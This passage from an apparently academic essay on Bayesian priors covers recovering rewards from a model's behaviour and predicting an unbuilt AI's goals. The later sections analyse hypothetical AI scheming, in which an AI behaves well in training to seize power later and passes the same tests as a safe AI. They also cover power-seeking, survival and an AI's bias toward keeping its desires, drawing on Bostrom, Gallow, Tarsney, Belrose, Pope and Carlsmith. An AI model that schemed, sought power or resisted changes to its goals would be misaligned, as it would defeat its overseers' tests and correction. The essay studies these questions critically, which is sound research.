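Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, use such a model to infer what a language model's training has rewarded. They train a model to produce less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward, and pair its completions with those of the original model. They try to recover the reward from the pairs alone, treating the trained model's completion in each pair as the preferred one. The reward is a weighted sum of features from a fixed encoder, and the weights have independent normal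 priors with mean 0. Bou and colleagues take a wide posterior as a sign that many reward functions fit the data. They report that the posterior narrows over successive rounds of data, and that training the original model on the recovered reward reduces toxicity about as much as training it on the true one.

A flat prior on the weights would often fail here. It gives no posterior if some set of weights ranks every pair correctly, for the same reason as with a perfectly consistent expert. Such weights always exist if there are no more pairs than features and the feature differences are linearly independent. In that case only the normal prior keeps the weights finite.

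The width of the posterior is also a less reliable measure of ambiguity than it seems, because Bou and colleagues approximate the posterior by a normal distribution with uncorrelated weights. Suppose two features always rise and fall together, so that choices reveal only the sum of their weights. Suppose also that each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1, the posterior is roughly normal, and the data determine the sum to within a standard deviation of 0.1. The data contain no information about the difference between the weights, so its true standard deviation is still 1.41. The uncorrelated approximation gives 0.14, which makes the difference look well determined. Training the original model on the recovered reward would not detect this error if the two features also moved together in the new training.

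### Directions that choices never settle

In that example, more varied data could separate the two features. Other ambiguities remain however many choices the AI observes. Adding the same constant to every utility doesn't change any decision, but the way one removes that constant can affect the prior. If one removes it by setting the utility of *B* to 0, and gives *A* and *C* independent normal priors with standard deviation τ, then the difference between *A* and *C* has a standard deviation of 1.41τ, while the difference between *A* and *B* has one of τ. Burgette, Puelz and Hahn (2019), in *A symmetric prior for multinomial probit models*, warn that the fitted probabilities of some widely used choice models depend strongly on which option is the reference. They propose a prior that treats all options alike. A flat prior on the differences avoids this particular problem, because it is flat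 whichever option is the reference.

The second ambiguity is between the scale of utility and the sharpness of choice. With α restored, the probability of choosing *A* depends only on α*d*, so doubling all the utilities and halving α leaves it unchanged. Choices alone therefore can't separate how much a person cares from how carefully they choose. Ramachandran and Amir treat α as a known parameter, and Bou and colleagues also fix it in advance, which sets the unit of utility by assumption.

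Once α is fixed, the bounds on the rewards matter. Ramachandran and Amir's efficiency proof requires *R*max to shrink in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of states. With α = 1, γ = 0.9 and *R*max = 0.001, two values of *Q*\* can differ by at most 0.02, so an expert choosing between two actions takes the better one with probability at most 0.505. Using this prior therefore means assuming that the expert acts almost at random. Ramachandran and Amir say the bound is no real restriction because one can rescale the rewards afterwards without changing the optimal behaviour, but rescaling after the learning can't undo the assumption's effect on the posterior.

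An AI could instead put a prior on α and learn it along with the utilities, but a flat prior on *d* produces a strange result. If *L*(α*d*) is the likelihood of the observed choices, the weight on each α is its prior probability times

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}L(\alpha d)\,dd=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}L(k)\,dk.$$

The last integral doesn't involve α. If α is equally likely a priori to be 1 or 4, the posterior probability that α = 1 is 0.8 for any record in which the person chose both options, regardless of how often they chose each one. With ten options there are nine free differences in utility, so any strongly connected record favours α = 1 by 4⁹, or about 262,000 to 1.

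With a wide proper prior on a single *d*, a probability of 0.8 is roughly right after a mixed record, because a mixed record is about a quarter as likely if α is 4. Unanimous records slightly favour α = 4, and the probability averages 0.5 over all possible records. The flat prior gives a probability only after mixed records, since it has no posterior after a unanimous one.

The third ambiguity arises when choices have later consequences. Suppose a person can go from home to the office by bus or to the park by bike, and she usually takes the bus. She may like the bus, or she may like being at the office. If the bus ride is worth 2 and the office nothing, or the ride nothing and the office 2, her choices at home have the same probabilities. *Potential-based shaping* is the general form of this reallocation. One assigns a number Φ(*s*) to each state, adds it to the reward for every action taken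 there, and subtracts the expected discounted value of Φ in the next state:

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\Phi(s)-\gamma\,E[\Phi(s')\mid s,a].$$

Along any sequence of actions, each later value of Φ is added once and subtracted once, so only the value at the starting point remains. All plans from that point gain the same amount, so the person's choices don't change. In the example, Φ is 2 at the office and 0 elsewhere, with no discounting.

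*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that behaviour identifies rewards only up to such changes, however rich the data. The result assumes that the observer knows how actions lead to new states and the expert chooses with Boltzmann probabilities, allowing for the randomness of later choices. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous states and actions, and adds that rewards can also differ on states and actions that have zero probability. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that, for any assignment of values to states and times, exactly one reward function makes the observed behaviour optimal with those values. In a problem with ten states and two actions in each, a full description of the behaviour at any one time therefore determines only ten of the twenty rewards.

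The ambiguity matters when the world changes. If the bus starts going to the park, a person who likes the bus still prefers it, while one who likes the office no longer has a reason to take it. Ramachandran and Amir argue for learning rewards instead of copying behaviour, because rewards let an AI work out what to do in a new environment. But two reward functions that explain the old behaviour equally well can lead to different actions there.

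Let *b* be the value of the ride and *o* the value of the office, with independent normal priors of mean 0 and standard deviation τ, and suppose the AI has learned that *b* + *o* is 2. Its distribution for *b* is then normal with mean 1 and standard deviation τ/√2, and observing more commutes will not change it. The AI's probability that she would still prefer the rerouted bus to the bike is 0.92 at τ = 1 and 0.56 at τ = 10, and it approaches 1/2 as τ grows. In this case, a wide prior gives the result one would want from a prior that expresses ignorance. With flat priors on both values, the weight on *b* stays flat, as the weight on *U* did when the survey bias also had a flat prior.

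One can also rule out some explanations in advance. Ramachandran and Amir attach rewards only to states, which excludes the possibility that the person likes the bus for its own sake. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, behaviour identifies state-only rewards up to a constant if the only shaping that produces another state-only reward uses the same Φ in every state. Whether this condition holds depends on where the actions lead. The restriction gives a definite answer by assuming that she doesn't like the bus itself, so if she does, the AI will wrongly predict that she will stop taking it after the route changes.

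### The paradox with an unknown unit of value

An unknown unit of value can also produce the Marginalization Paradox. Suppose an AI assistant offers a person option *A* on one occasion and option *B* on another, and records how long she takes to accept each. Assume each waiting time follows an exponential distribution whose rate is proportional to the option's value to her. In the assistant's units, *B* has value φ and *A* has value θφ, so *A* is worth θ times as much as *B*. The assistant's task is to estimate θ, while φ depends on an arbitrary unit.

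This problem has the same structure as the problem of the two lamps, and it also fits the Boltzmann model. If both options are available and the person takes whichever she would accept first, she takes *A* with probability θ/(1 + θ), which is the Boltzmann probability for a utility difference of log θ. Fang and colleagues mention this interpretation of choices in terms of exponential variables. The Boltzmann utility is the logarithm of value as defined here, so changing the unit of value adds the same constant to every utility.

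Suppose the assistant has two modules. One receives both waiting times, and the other receives only their ratio *z*, the time for *B* divided by the time for *A*. Both start with even odds that θ is 1/2 or 2, and the first also has a flat prior on φ. Lindqvist and Taraldsen's formulas for the lamps give each θ a weight of θ/(θ + *z*)³ in the first module and θ/(θ + *z*)² in the second.

Suppose the person takes equally long to accept each option, so that *z* is 1. The prior and the evidence are then symmetric between *A* and *B*, and the second module gives each value of θ a probability of 1/2. But the first module gives a probability of 2/3 that *B* is worth twice as much as *A*. As with the lamps, putting the flat prior on the value of *A* instead reverses the first module's odds, and using the prior 1/φ makes both modules give 1/2.

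The problem doesn't disappear if the assistant sees only choices. The likelihood then depends on θ alone, but a programmer who gives both values flat priors over the positive numbers still has to remove φ to get a prior for θ. Whelan regards such a prior as equivalent to one that is flat in the logarithms of the values. His reason is that the two differ only by a factor that depends on the sum of the logarithms, which doesn't affect choices. But dropping this factor means cancelling an infinite integral, and the result depends on what one holds fixed. If the person chooses each option twice, the possible answers are:

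| How the programmer removes the unit | Resulting prior on θ | Posterior for the choice probability *p* | Probability that she prefers *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the product of the two values fixed | 1/θ | Beta(2, 2) | 1/2 |
| Holding the value of *B* fixed | flat | Beta(3, 1) | 7/8 |
| Holding the value of *A* fixed | 1/θ² | Beta(1, 3) | 1/8 |

Truncating the priors gives yet another answer. If both values are uniform between 0 and *L*, the difference in utility, *d*, has the density ½*e*^(−|*d*|) for every *L*, so its prior is proper and doesn't flatten as *L* grows. After three choices of *A* and one of *B*, this prior gives a probability of 0.76 that the person prefers *A*, compared with 0.875 under Haldane's prior.

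If both values have the prior 1/φ instead, all three ways of removing the unit lead to the same prior on θ, proportional to 1/θ, so the choice of reference option no longer matters. But this prior is flat in the difference in utility, which makes it Haldane's prior again, and it gives no proper posterior after three choices of *A* and none of *B*. The assistant can keep 1/φ for the unit and use a proper prior for θ, such as the one that makes *p* uniform. Three choices of *A* then give a 94% probability that she prefers *A*.

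## An observer unsure of an AI's goals

Someone predicting the behavior of an AI that hasn't been built yet has no choices or waiting times to learn from, so the prediction has to come entirely from the prior. Two philosophers have recently worked out what to expect if such an AI's desires are a random sample from all possible desires. Both use proper priors, but their conclusions partly conflict. Widening their priors towards a flat one doesn't settle the disagreement, because the predictions depend on the prior's shape, not its spread, and that shape disappears in the flat limit.

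### Desires drawn at random

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argues that an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, but that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as survival, resources and better technology. Bostrom calls this *instrumental convergence*, and it is part of his case for expecting superintelligent AI to be catastrophic by default. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the idea on Sia, an imaginary superintelligent agent whose desires the observer knows nothing about.

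A *desire function* *D* assigns each of finitely many possible worlds a number measuring how well it satisfies Sia's desires. Sia performs the act with the highest expected utility, given the probability *P_A*(*W*) of each world *W* under each act *A*. The observer knows the acts and these probabilities but not *D*. Under Gallow's prior over *D*, each world's value is distributed symmetrically around the same mean, and the values are independent, so learning how much Sia likes some worlds gives the observer no information about the others.

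Under these conditions Sia is as likely to prefer *A* to *B* as *B* to *A*, whatever the two acts are. The difference between their expected utilities is a weighted sum of the worlds' values, and the weights add up to zero, so the common mean cancels. What remains is a sum of independent quantities that are each symmetric around zero, so the difference is also symmetric around zero.

With three or more acts, the odds can be uneven. Gallow assumes here that each world includes a record of what Sia did, so no two acts can lead to the same world. Each of *n* acts then has a probability of at least 1/2^(*n*−1) of being the best, which is 25% for three acts. He thinks real decisions fit this assumption, because an AI may care about how an outcome comes about. For example, an AI that most wants to calculate digits of π might not want to take time off to disempower humanity.

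Gallow gets a more specific result by adding the assumption that every world's value has the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. The standard deviation of an act's expected utility is then

$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}.$$

The standard deviation of an act's expected utility equals σ if the act leads to one world for certain, and it shrinks as the act spreads its probability over more worlds. An act whose expected utility varies widely is more often the best of the group, and also more often the worst. So Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance.

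Gallow finds two other biases, in decisions with several stages. Suppose Sia can take one prize now or wait and pick her favourite of four others. She takes the first prize only if she likes it best of all five, so she waits with probability 0.8. The second bias is towards keeping her desires, for a similar reason. Suppose changing them would make her choose *a*, while keeping them leaves her free to choose *a* or *b*. She accepts the change only if the world where she changes is her favourite of the three possible worlds, which has probability 1/3.

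Gallow thinks none of this gets very far towards Bostrom's conclusion. Sia might leave more to chance by enhancing her own mind, since she can't foresee what she would do afterwards. A bias towards having more choices isn't a bias towards survival either. Gallow imagines a game in which Sia can stop and live, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same decision again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so random desires can favour it. He also distinguishes what would be useful from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail.

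Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that Sia's desires are a random sample, although he thinks it reasonable to expect training to favour some desires over others. Even under that assumption, "random" needs a more definite meaning than his three conditions give it.

### One flat limit, several predictions

Suppose act *A* leads to one world for certain, while *B* and *C* each lead to one of four other worlds with equal probability. There are nine worlds in all. If the desires are normal, the expected utility of *A* has standard deviation σ, and those of *B* and *C* have σ/2. The probability that *A* is best is

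$$\frac14+\frac{\arcsin 0.8}{2\pi}\approx 0.40,$$

and *B* and *C* have about 0.30 each. Since σ has cancelled, these numbers are the same for every spread.

Each world's value could instead have a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal but has much heavier tails. The average of four independent Cauchy values has the same distribution as a single one. All three acts therefore have the same distribution of expected utility, and each is best with probability 1/3, again at every spread.

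Both priors become flat as they widen, in the sense described earlier. The same flat prior is therefore the limit of priors that give a probability of 0.40 and of priors that give 1/3. Used directly, the flat prior does not give a probability.

The Cauchy distribution arguably breaks Gallow's rules, because its tails are too heavy for it to have a mean, but related distributions that satisfy the rules can give almost the same result. The Cauchy is one of the symmetric stable distributions, which have an index α between 0 and 2. The average of four independent values from such a distribution has 4^(1/α − 1) times the spread of one value. This factor is 1/2 for the normal distribution (α = 2) and 1 for the Cauchy (α = 1). Every symmetric stable distribution with α above 1 has a mean and satisfies Gallow's conditions. At α = 1.1 the factor is 0.88 and *A* is best with probability about 0.34,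 and this probability approaches 1/3 as α falls toward 1.

The stable distributions are not the only alternatives. All the distributions below satisfy Gallow's three conditions:

| Distribution of each world's value | Probability that *A* is best |
|---|---|
| Two narrow peaks, equally far above and below the mean | 0.47 |
| Uniform over an interval | 0.42 |
| Normal | 0.40 |
| Stable with α = 1.1 | 0.34 |
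| Random sign, with the size spread evenly over very many orders of magnitude | 0.28 |

The last row reverses the bias. It uses the prior proportional to 1/|*D*|, which doesn't change with the unit, but with both ends cut off. The value of one world usually dwarfs the others, and eight times out of nine that world belongs to *B* or *C*. If Sia loves it, she takes the act that might lead there. She chooses *B* and *C* with probability 0.36 each, so each is more likely than the act that leaves nothing to chance. Gallow says that his result about chance requires normally distributed desires. The table suggests that the result depends mostly on this assumption, which ignorance about Sia doesn't justify.

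The flat limit doesn't preserve the equal odds between two acts. If the mean for *A*'s world is raised by σ and the other means stay at zero, the prior still becomes flat as σ grows, but Sia prefers *A* to *B* 81% of the time at every σ. The equal odds come from giving all worlds the same mean, not from flatness.

The probability that Sia waits for a better prize is more robust. It is 0.8 for every distribution in the table, because she knows which prize each act leads to and only her ranking of the prizes matters. The shape of the prior starts to matter when she is unsure which prize an act will lead to.

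### Finitely many outcomes need no improper prior

The spread dropped out of these calculations because a utility function's zero and unit are arbitrary. So a wider prior over *D* doesn't represent more ignorance about what she prefers.

A better approach is to remove the zero and the unit before choosing a prior. One can subtract the average of the values from each value, then divide the results by the square root of the sum of their squares. Each pattern of preferences then becomes a point on a circle if there are three worlds, or on a sphere of *n* − 2 dimensions if there are *n*. (An agent that likes all worlds equally needs a separate point.) The sphere has a finite area, so a uniform distribution over it is a proper prior and no limit is needed. Independent normal desires with a common mean and spread σ give exactly this distribution for any σ.

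Another candidate besides the uniform distribution on the sphere comes from setting the worst world's utility to 0 and the best world's to 1. With three worlds, a preference is then a ranking plus a number *r* between 0 and 1, the utility of the middle world. It seems just as natural to make *r* uniform, and independent uniform desires do this. The probability that *r* lies between 1/4 and 3/4 is 54% under the uniform prior on the sphere (a circle when there are three worlds), 50% when *r* is uniform, and 43% under Cauchy desires.

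Symmetry among the worlds makes the six rankings equally likely, but it doesn't constrain *r*. One could also require that turning all of Sia's likes into dislikes makes no difference. Then the distribution of *r* has to be symmetric around 1/2, but it can still have any shape on one side of 1/2.

For finitely many outcomes, an improper prior is unnecessary. The remaining dispute is over which proper prior to use. This has practical consequences, because an agent with *r* near 0 cares almost only about getting the best outcome, while one with *r* near 1 cares almost only about avoiding the worst.

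### Which predictions survive every choice of prior

Instead of choosing one prior, Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for predictions that hold under every prior in a large class. His agent assigns utilities between 0 and 1 to three or more outcomes. He requires that the prior stay the same when outcomes swap utilities, that every region of possible utility functions with positive volume have positive probability, and that the agent almost surely care about something. These conditions are weaker than Gallow's in that they don't require the utilities to be independent or symmetric around their mean.

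Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first, whatever the prior. If the larger set of lotteries completely surrounds the smaller one, the agent is almost certain to choose the position with the larger set and would accept some risk to get it.

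Tarsney applies this to survival. A destroyed agent faces a single lottery, which it could more or less have had by staying alive and doing nothing. Free information can't shrink the set of available lotteries either, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. He thinks the same is true of money, energy and computing power, though only with a good deal of idealisation.

In Gallow's setting, however, one position can never offer all the lotteries of another, because the worlds record which choice Sia made. Being alive and idle is then a different outcome from being dead, and she might prefer one to the other. Tarsney's second pair of definitions allows for this by relabelling the outcomes before comparing the sets of lotteries. If the relabelled smaller set lies inside the larger one, away from its edge, the agent is still more likely than not to choose the more powerful position,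 but no longer certain to.

Tarsney also proves that no definition of power can rank all positions and still predict choices under every prior in his class. His proof uses two positions. With ten possible outcomes, an agent in the first position rules out one outcome and faces a fair lottery over the other nine. In the second, it picks one outcome to have a 25% chance, and the other nine have a 1/12 chance each. An agent that is content with every outcome but one gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and 0.92 from the second. An agent that wants only one outcome gets 0.11 from the first and 0.25 from the second. A prior in Tarsney's class can put nearly all its probability on either kind of agent.

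The same contrast matters for the three acts. None of Tarsney's definitions ranks them, since each act offers just one lottery. Suppose Sia wants one of the nine worlds and is nearly indifferent among the rest. *A* leads to the world she wants with probability 1/9, so she chooses *A* only 11% of the time. She also prefers *B* to *A* two times out of three, which Gallow's symmetry condition rules out. If instead she finds six worlds good and three bad, she chooses *A* 62% of the time.

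If a prior treats the worlds alike, the probability that *A* is best is at least 1/9, because *A*'s world has a 1/9 chance of being Sia's favourite, and *A* is certainly best if it is. So the observer can make only a weak prediction. Gallow's symmetry condition excludes, among others, agents that want one rare thing, which are close to the single-minded AIs in many well-known examples of what could go wrong.

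Tarsney concludes that there is truth in the idea that AIs would seek power by default, but that it may not predict much when every option opens some possibilities and closes others. He thinks it would predict more if an AI had a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every random agent would find that attractive unless gaining it required large sacrifices or the agent already expected something very good. He thinks the idea may predict little in a world of many competing powers.

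Gallow calls the convergence thesis mostly false, so he and Tarsney disagree, but more about what decisions an AI will face than about priors. A prior over the AI's goals can't settle which decisions it will face. Gallow says he knows of no natural way to spread probabilities over decisions, and Tarsney leaves open when seeking power would also mean disempowering others.

### Why the share of harmful goals depends on the order

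Both models assume a finite number of outcomes, but informal arguments about AI often concern goals that someone could describe in words, and there are infinitely many of these. A common claim is that most possible goals would be disastrous for humanity, so an AI with an unknown goal will probably be dangerous.

No distribution can give equal probability to every item on an infinite list. The share of harmful goals among the first *N* can still be calculated, but the value it approaches as *N* grows depends on how the list is ordered. If harmful and harmless goals alternate, the share approaches 50%. If each harmless goal follows 99 harmful ones, it approaches 99%, and if each harmful goal follows 99 harmless ones, it approaches 1%. All three lists contain exactly the same goals, each at some finite position. The second list doesn't have more harmful goals than the third, since harmful and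 harmless goals can be paired one to one in both.

Listing goals by the length of their descriptions would be more natural, but the order depends on the language used to describe them. This approach also has a side effect familiar from Flatland. About half of all strings of up to *k* bits have exactly *k* bits, however large *k* is. Someone who gives these strings equal probability therefore expects the AI's goal to be about as complicated as the cut-off allows, which looks like a strong and odd opinion about goals.

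The problem in the Sirius example arises even with a finite list of goals. If 1,000 goals are harmful and one is harmless, equal weight on each goal makes harm nearly certain, while equal weight on "harmful" and "harmless" makes it 50% likely. The observer needs to know something about how the AI gets its goal to choose between these weightings.

### Belrose and Pope against counting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue against one argument of this kind, about *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training in order to gain power later. The argument, set out in a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is that an AI that does well in training without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now would serve nearly all of them. There are therefore "more"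 possible schemers, so training will probably produce one.

Belrose and Pope answer with a parody. There are far more ways for a neural network to memorise its training data than to generalise, because a network that has learned a general rule must give specific answers to questions outside the data, while one that has only memorised can give any answer. In their example, a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems, out of 100 million possible pairs of numbers with 19,999 possible sums. Of all the functions that fit the 992 problems, the share that get even half of the remaining problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute, yet trained networks do generalise.

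Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data, so an inability to represent them doesn't explain why ordinary training avoids them. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit the training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data. Many such networks lie close to the ones ordinary training finds.

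They blame the *principle of indifference*, another name for Laplace's principle. They say coins and dice seem to support it only because people design them to land evenly. Someone who gave equal weight to every orientation in which a die could come to rest would predict that dice often balance on a corner.

Belrose and Pope also consider philosopher Michael Huemer's restricted version of the principle of indifference, which applies only to the variables that explain the others. This would save the counting argument if an AI had a separate "goal slot" that determined its behaviour. They think it more accurate to say that an AI learns many habits of behaviour, some of which people describe as goals. On that view, behaviour explains goals, so indifference about goals isn't legitimate even under Huemer's version. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or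 less.

Carlsmith replied that he prefers a looser argument, that a possibility which can come about in many ways deserves substantial weight until there is evidence against it. He doesn't claim equal probabilities. He compares it to guessing where Bob had dinner in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Without knowing Bob's tastes, it would be strange to feel sure that he didn't eat Chinese food. Learning that Bob went golfing at the weekend, in a city with far more cinemas than golf courses, would refute one guess based on counting but would be little evidence about where he had dinner.

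In the restaurant example, equal weight on each restaurant gives a probability of 0.91 for Chinese, and equal weight on each cuisine gives 0.33. Both are substantial, so here the conclusion doesn't depend on how one divides up the possibilities. With infinitely many goals, as above, the probability can be anything between 0 and 1, so Carlsmith's argument needs some further reason to exclude values near 0 or 1.

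But Belrose and Pope can't justify 0.1% by rejecting the principle of indifference either, because without it the count gives no probability for scheming at all. To support a low number, they need evidence that training steers away from schemers. They briefly offer some. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. Carlsmith says that this kind of evidence is worth arguing for directly, and would matter more than the merits of counting. That seems right, and would be even if every objection to the principle of indifference failed.

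### Counting programs instead of functions

Several critics of the post think the parody should have counted programs, or settings of a network's parameters, because many different programs compute the same simple function.

In the addition example, a table of the 992 answers needs about 14,200 bits. Suppose a rule for addition needs 500. In a program of 20,000 bits, the rule leaves 19,500 bits free, so 2^19,500 programs begin with it, and they all add correctly if they ignore the remaining bits. The table leaves only 5,800 bits free, so 2^5,800 programs begin with it. Equal weight on programs therefore favours the general rule by a factor of about 2^13,700, although equal weight on functions favours memorising.

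Equal weight on programs gives a function a weight of roughly 2^(−*k*), where *k* is the length of its shortest program. An observer can use these weights as a prior over an infinite list of goals. If no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to 1 or less, so dividing by their total gives a proper prior. The share of harmful goals then no longer depends on the order of the list, because reordering a convergent sum of positive numbers doesn't change its value.

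The weight a simplicity prior gives a goal depends on the programming language used to describe it. If a program of *c* bits translates one language into another, the weights in the two languages can differ by a factor of up to about 2^*c*, which is about 10^30 for a 100-bit translator. The goal "what people want" is likely in a language that has a single short word for it, and very unlikely in one where it must be defined in terms of physics. Belrose and Pope similarly object that if "simple" means having a short description in a language chosen to give likely hypotheses short descriptions, then calling a hypothesis simple just means calling it likely.

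Even with the language fixed, it isn't clear whether simplicity favours schemers or helpful AIs. In a later exchange below the post, recent enough to discuss GPT-5, one commenter argues that the counting and simplicity arguments are the same. The commenter reasons that a program that leaves its goal to whatever random bits follow is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness, so schemers with arbitrary goals do well on simplicity. But the commenter concedes that deception takes extra computation, since a schemer has to keep track of both the truth and its story, so a prior that penalises slow programs would count against schemers.

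Another commenter asks what counting goals still contributes once they are weighted by simplicity, and cites a video game experiment by Langosco and colleagues. In the original training games, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games was enough to fix this. A vast number of other rules would have fitted the new training data and failed elsewhere, but the AI didn't learn any of them.

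The coin experiment is good evidence that counting alone poorly predicts what training produces, but it isn't much evidence about scheming, because the AI in the game couldn't have schemed. An AI that understands training well enough to play along could behave well in training with any simple goal, so fitting the data wouldn't single out the goal its designers intended.

### Using a set of priors

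An observer who can't justify any one prior could keep all those that seem reasonable and report the range of probabilities they give. For the three acts, every prior that meets Gallow's conditions gives *A* a probability between 0.25 and 0.50. Tarsney's conditions allow a wider range, from 0.11 to at least 0.62. An observer who uses the wider range would pay up to 11p for a ticket worth £1 if Sia chooses *A*, would sell one only at or above the top of the range, and would not trade at prices in between.

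A set of priors seems to represent ignorance better than any flat prior. It distinguishes knowing that a coin is fair from knowing nothing about it, which a single probability of 1/2 does not do. It also avoids Norton's objection to calling any single prior an "ignorance prior". However, it may not be enough to determine an action. If the choice between deploying an AI and holding it back depends on whether the risk is above 30%, and the set gives a range from 11% to 62%, the observer needs another rule to decide, such as planning for the worst prior in the set.

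The observer must still decide which priors belong in the set. Suppose an AI takes a series of independent tests and has an unknown chance *p* of doing something harmful in each. Consider the set of all beta priors for *p* whose two parameters add up to 2. Before any tests, the probability of harm in the next one ranges from 0 to 1 across the set, which looks like complete ignorance. After ten harmless tests it ranges from 0 to 0.17, and after a hundred from 0 to 0.02. But if the parameters can have any total, the range is still 0 to 1 after a hundred harmless tests, because some of the priors are concentrated so tightly near *p* = 1 that the tests barely change them. The observer therefore has to restrict the set to learn from the tests, and choosing a total of 2 is much like choosing a width for a single prior.

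Scheming is harder still, because a capable schemer would pass the same tests as a safe AI. If both are certain to pass, the tests leave the probability of scheming unchanged under every prior in the set. An observer who starts with a range from 0.1% to 50% still has that range after a hundred tests. To narrow it, the observer needs evidence whose probability depends on whether the AI is scheming, such as evidence about how training shapes goals or what happens inside the network.
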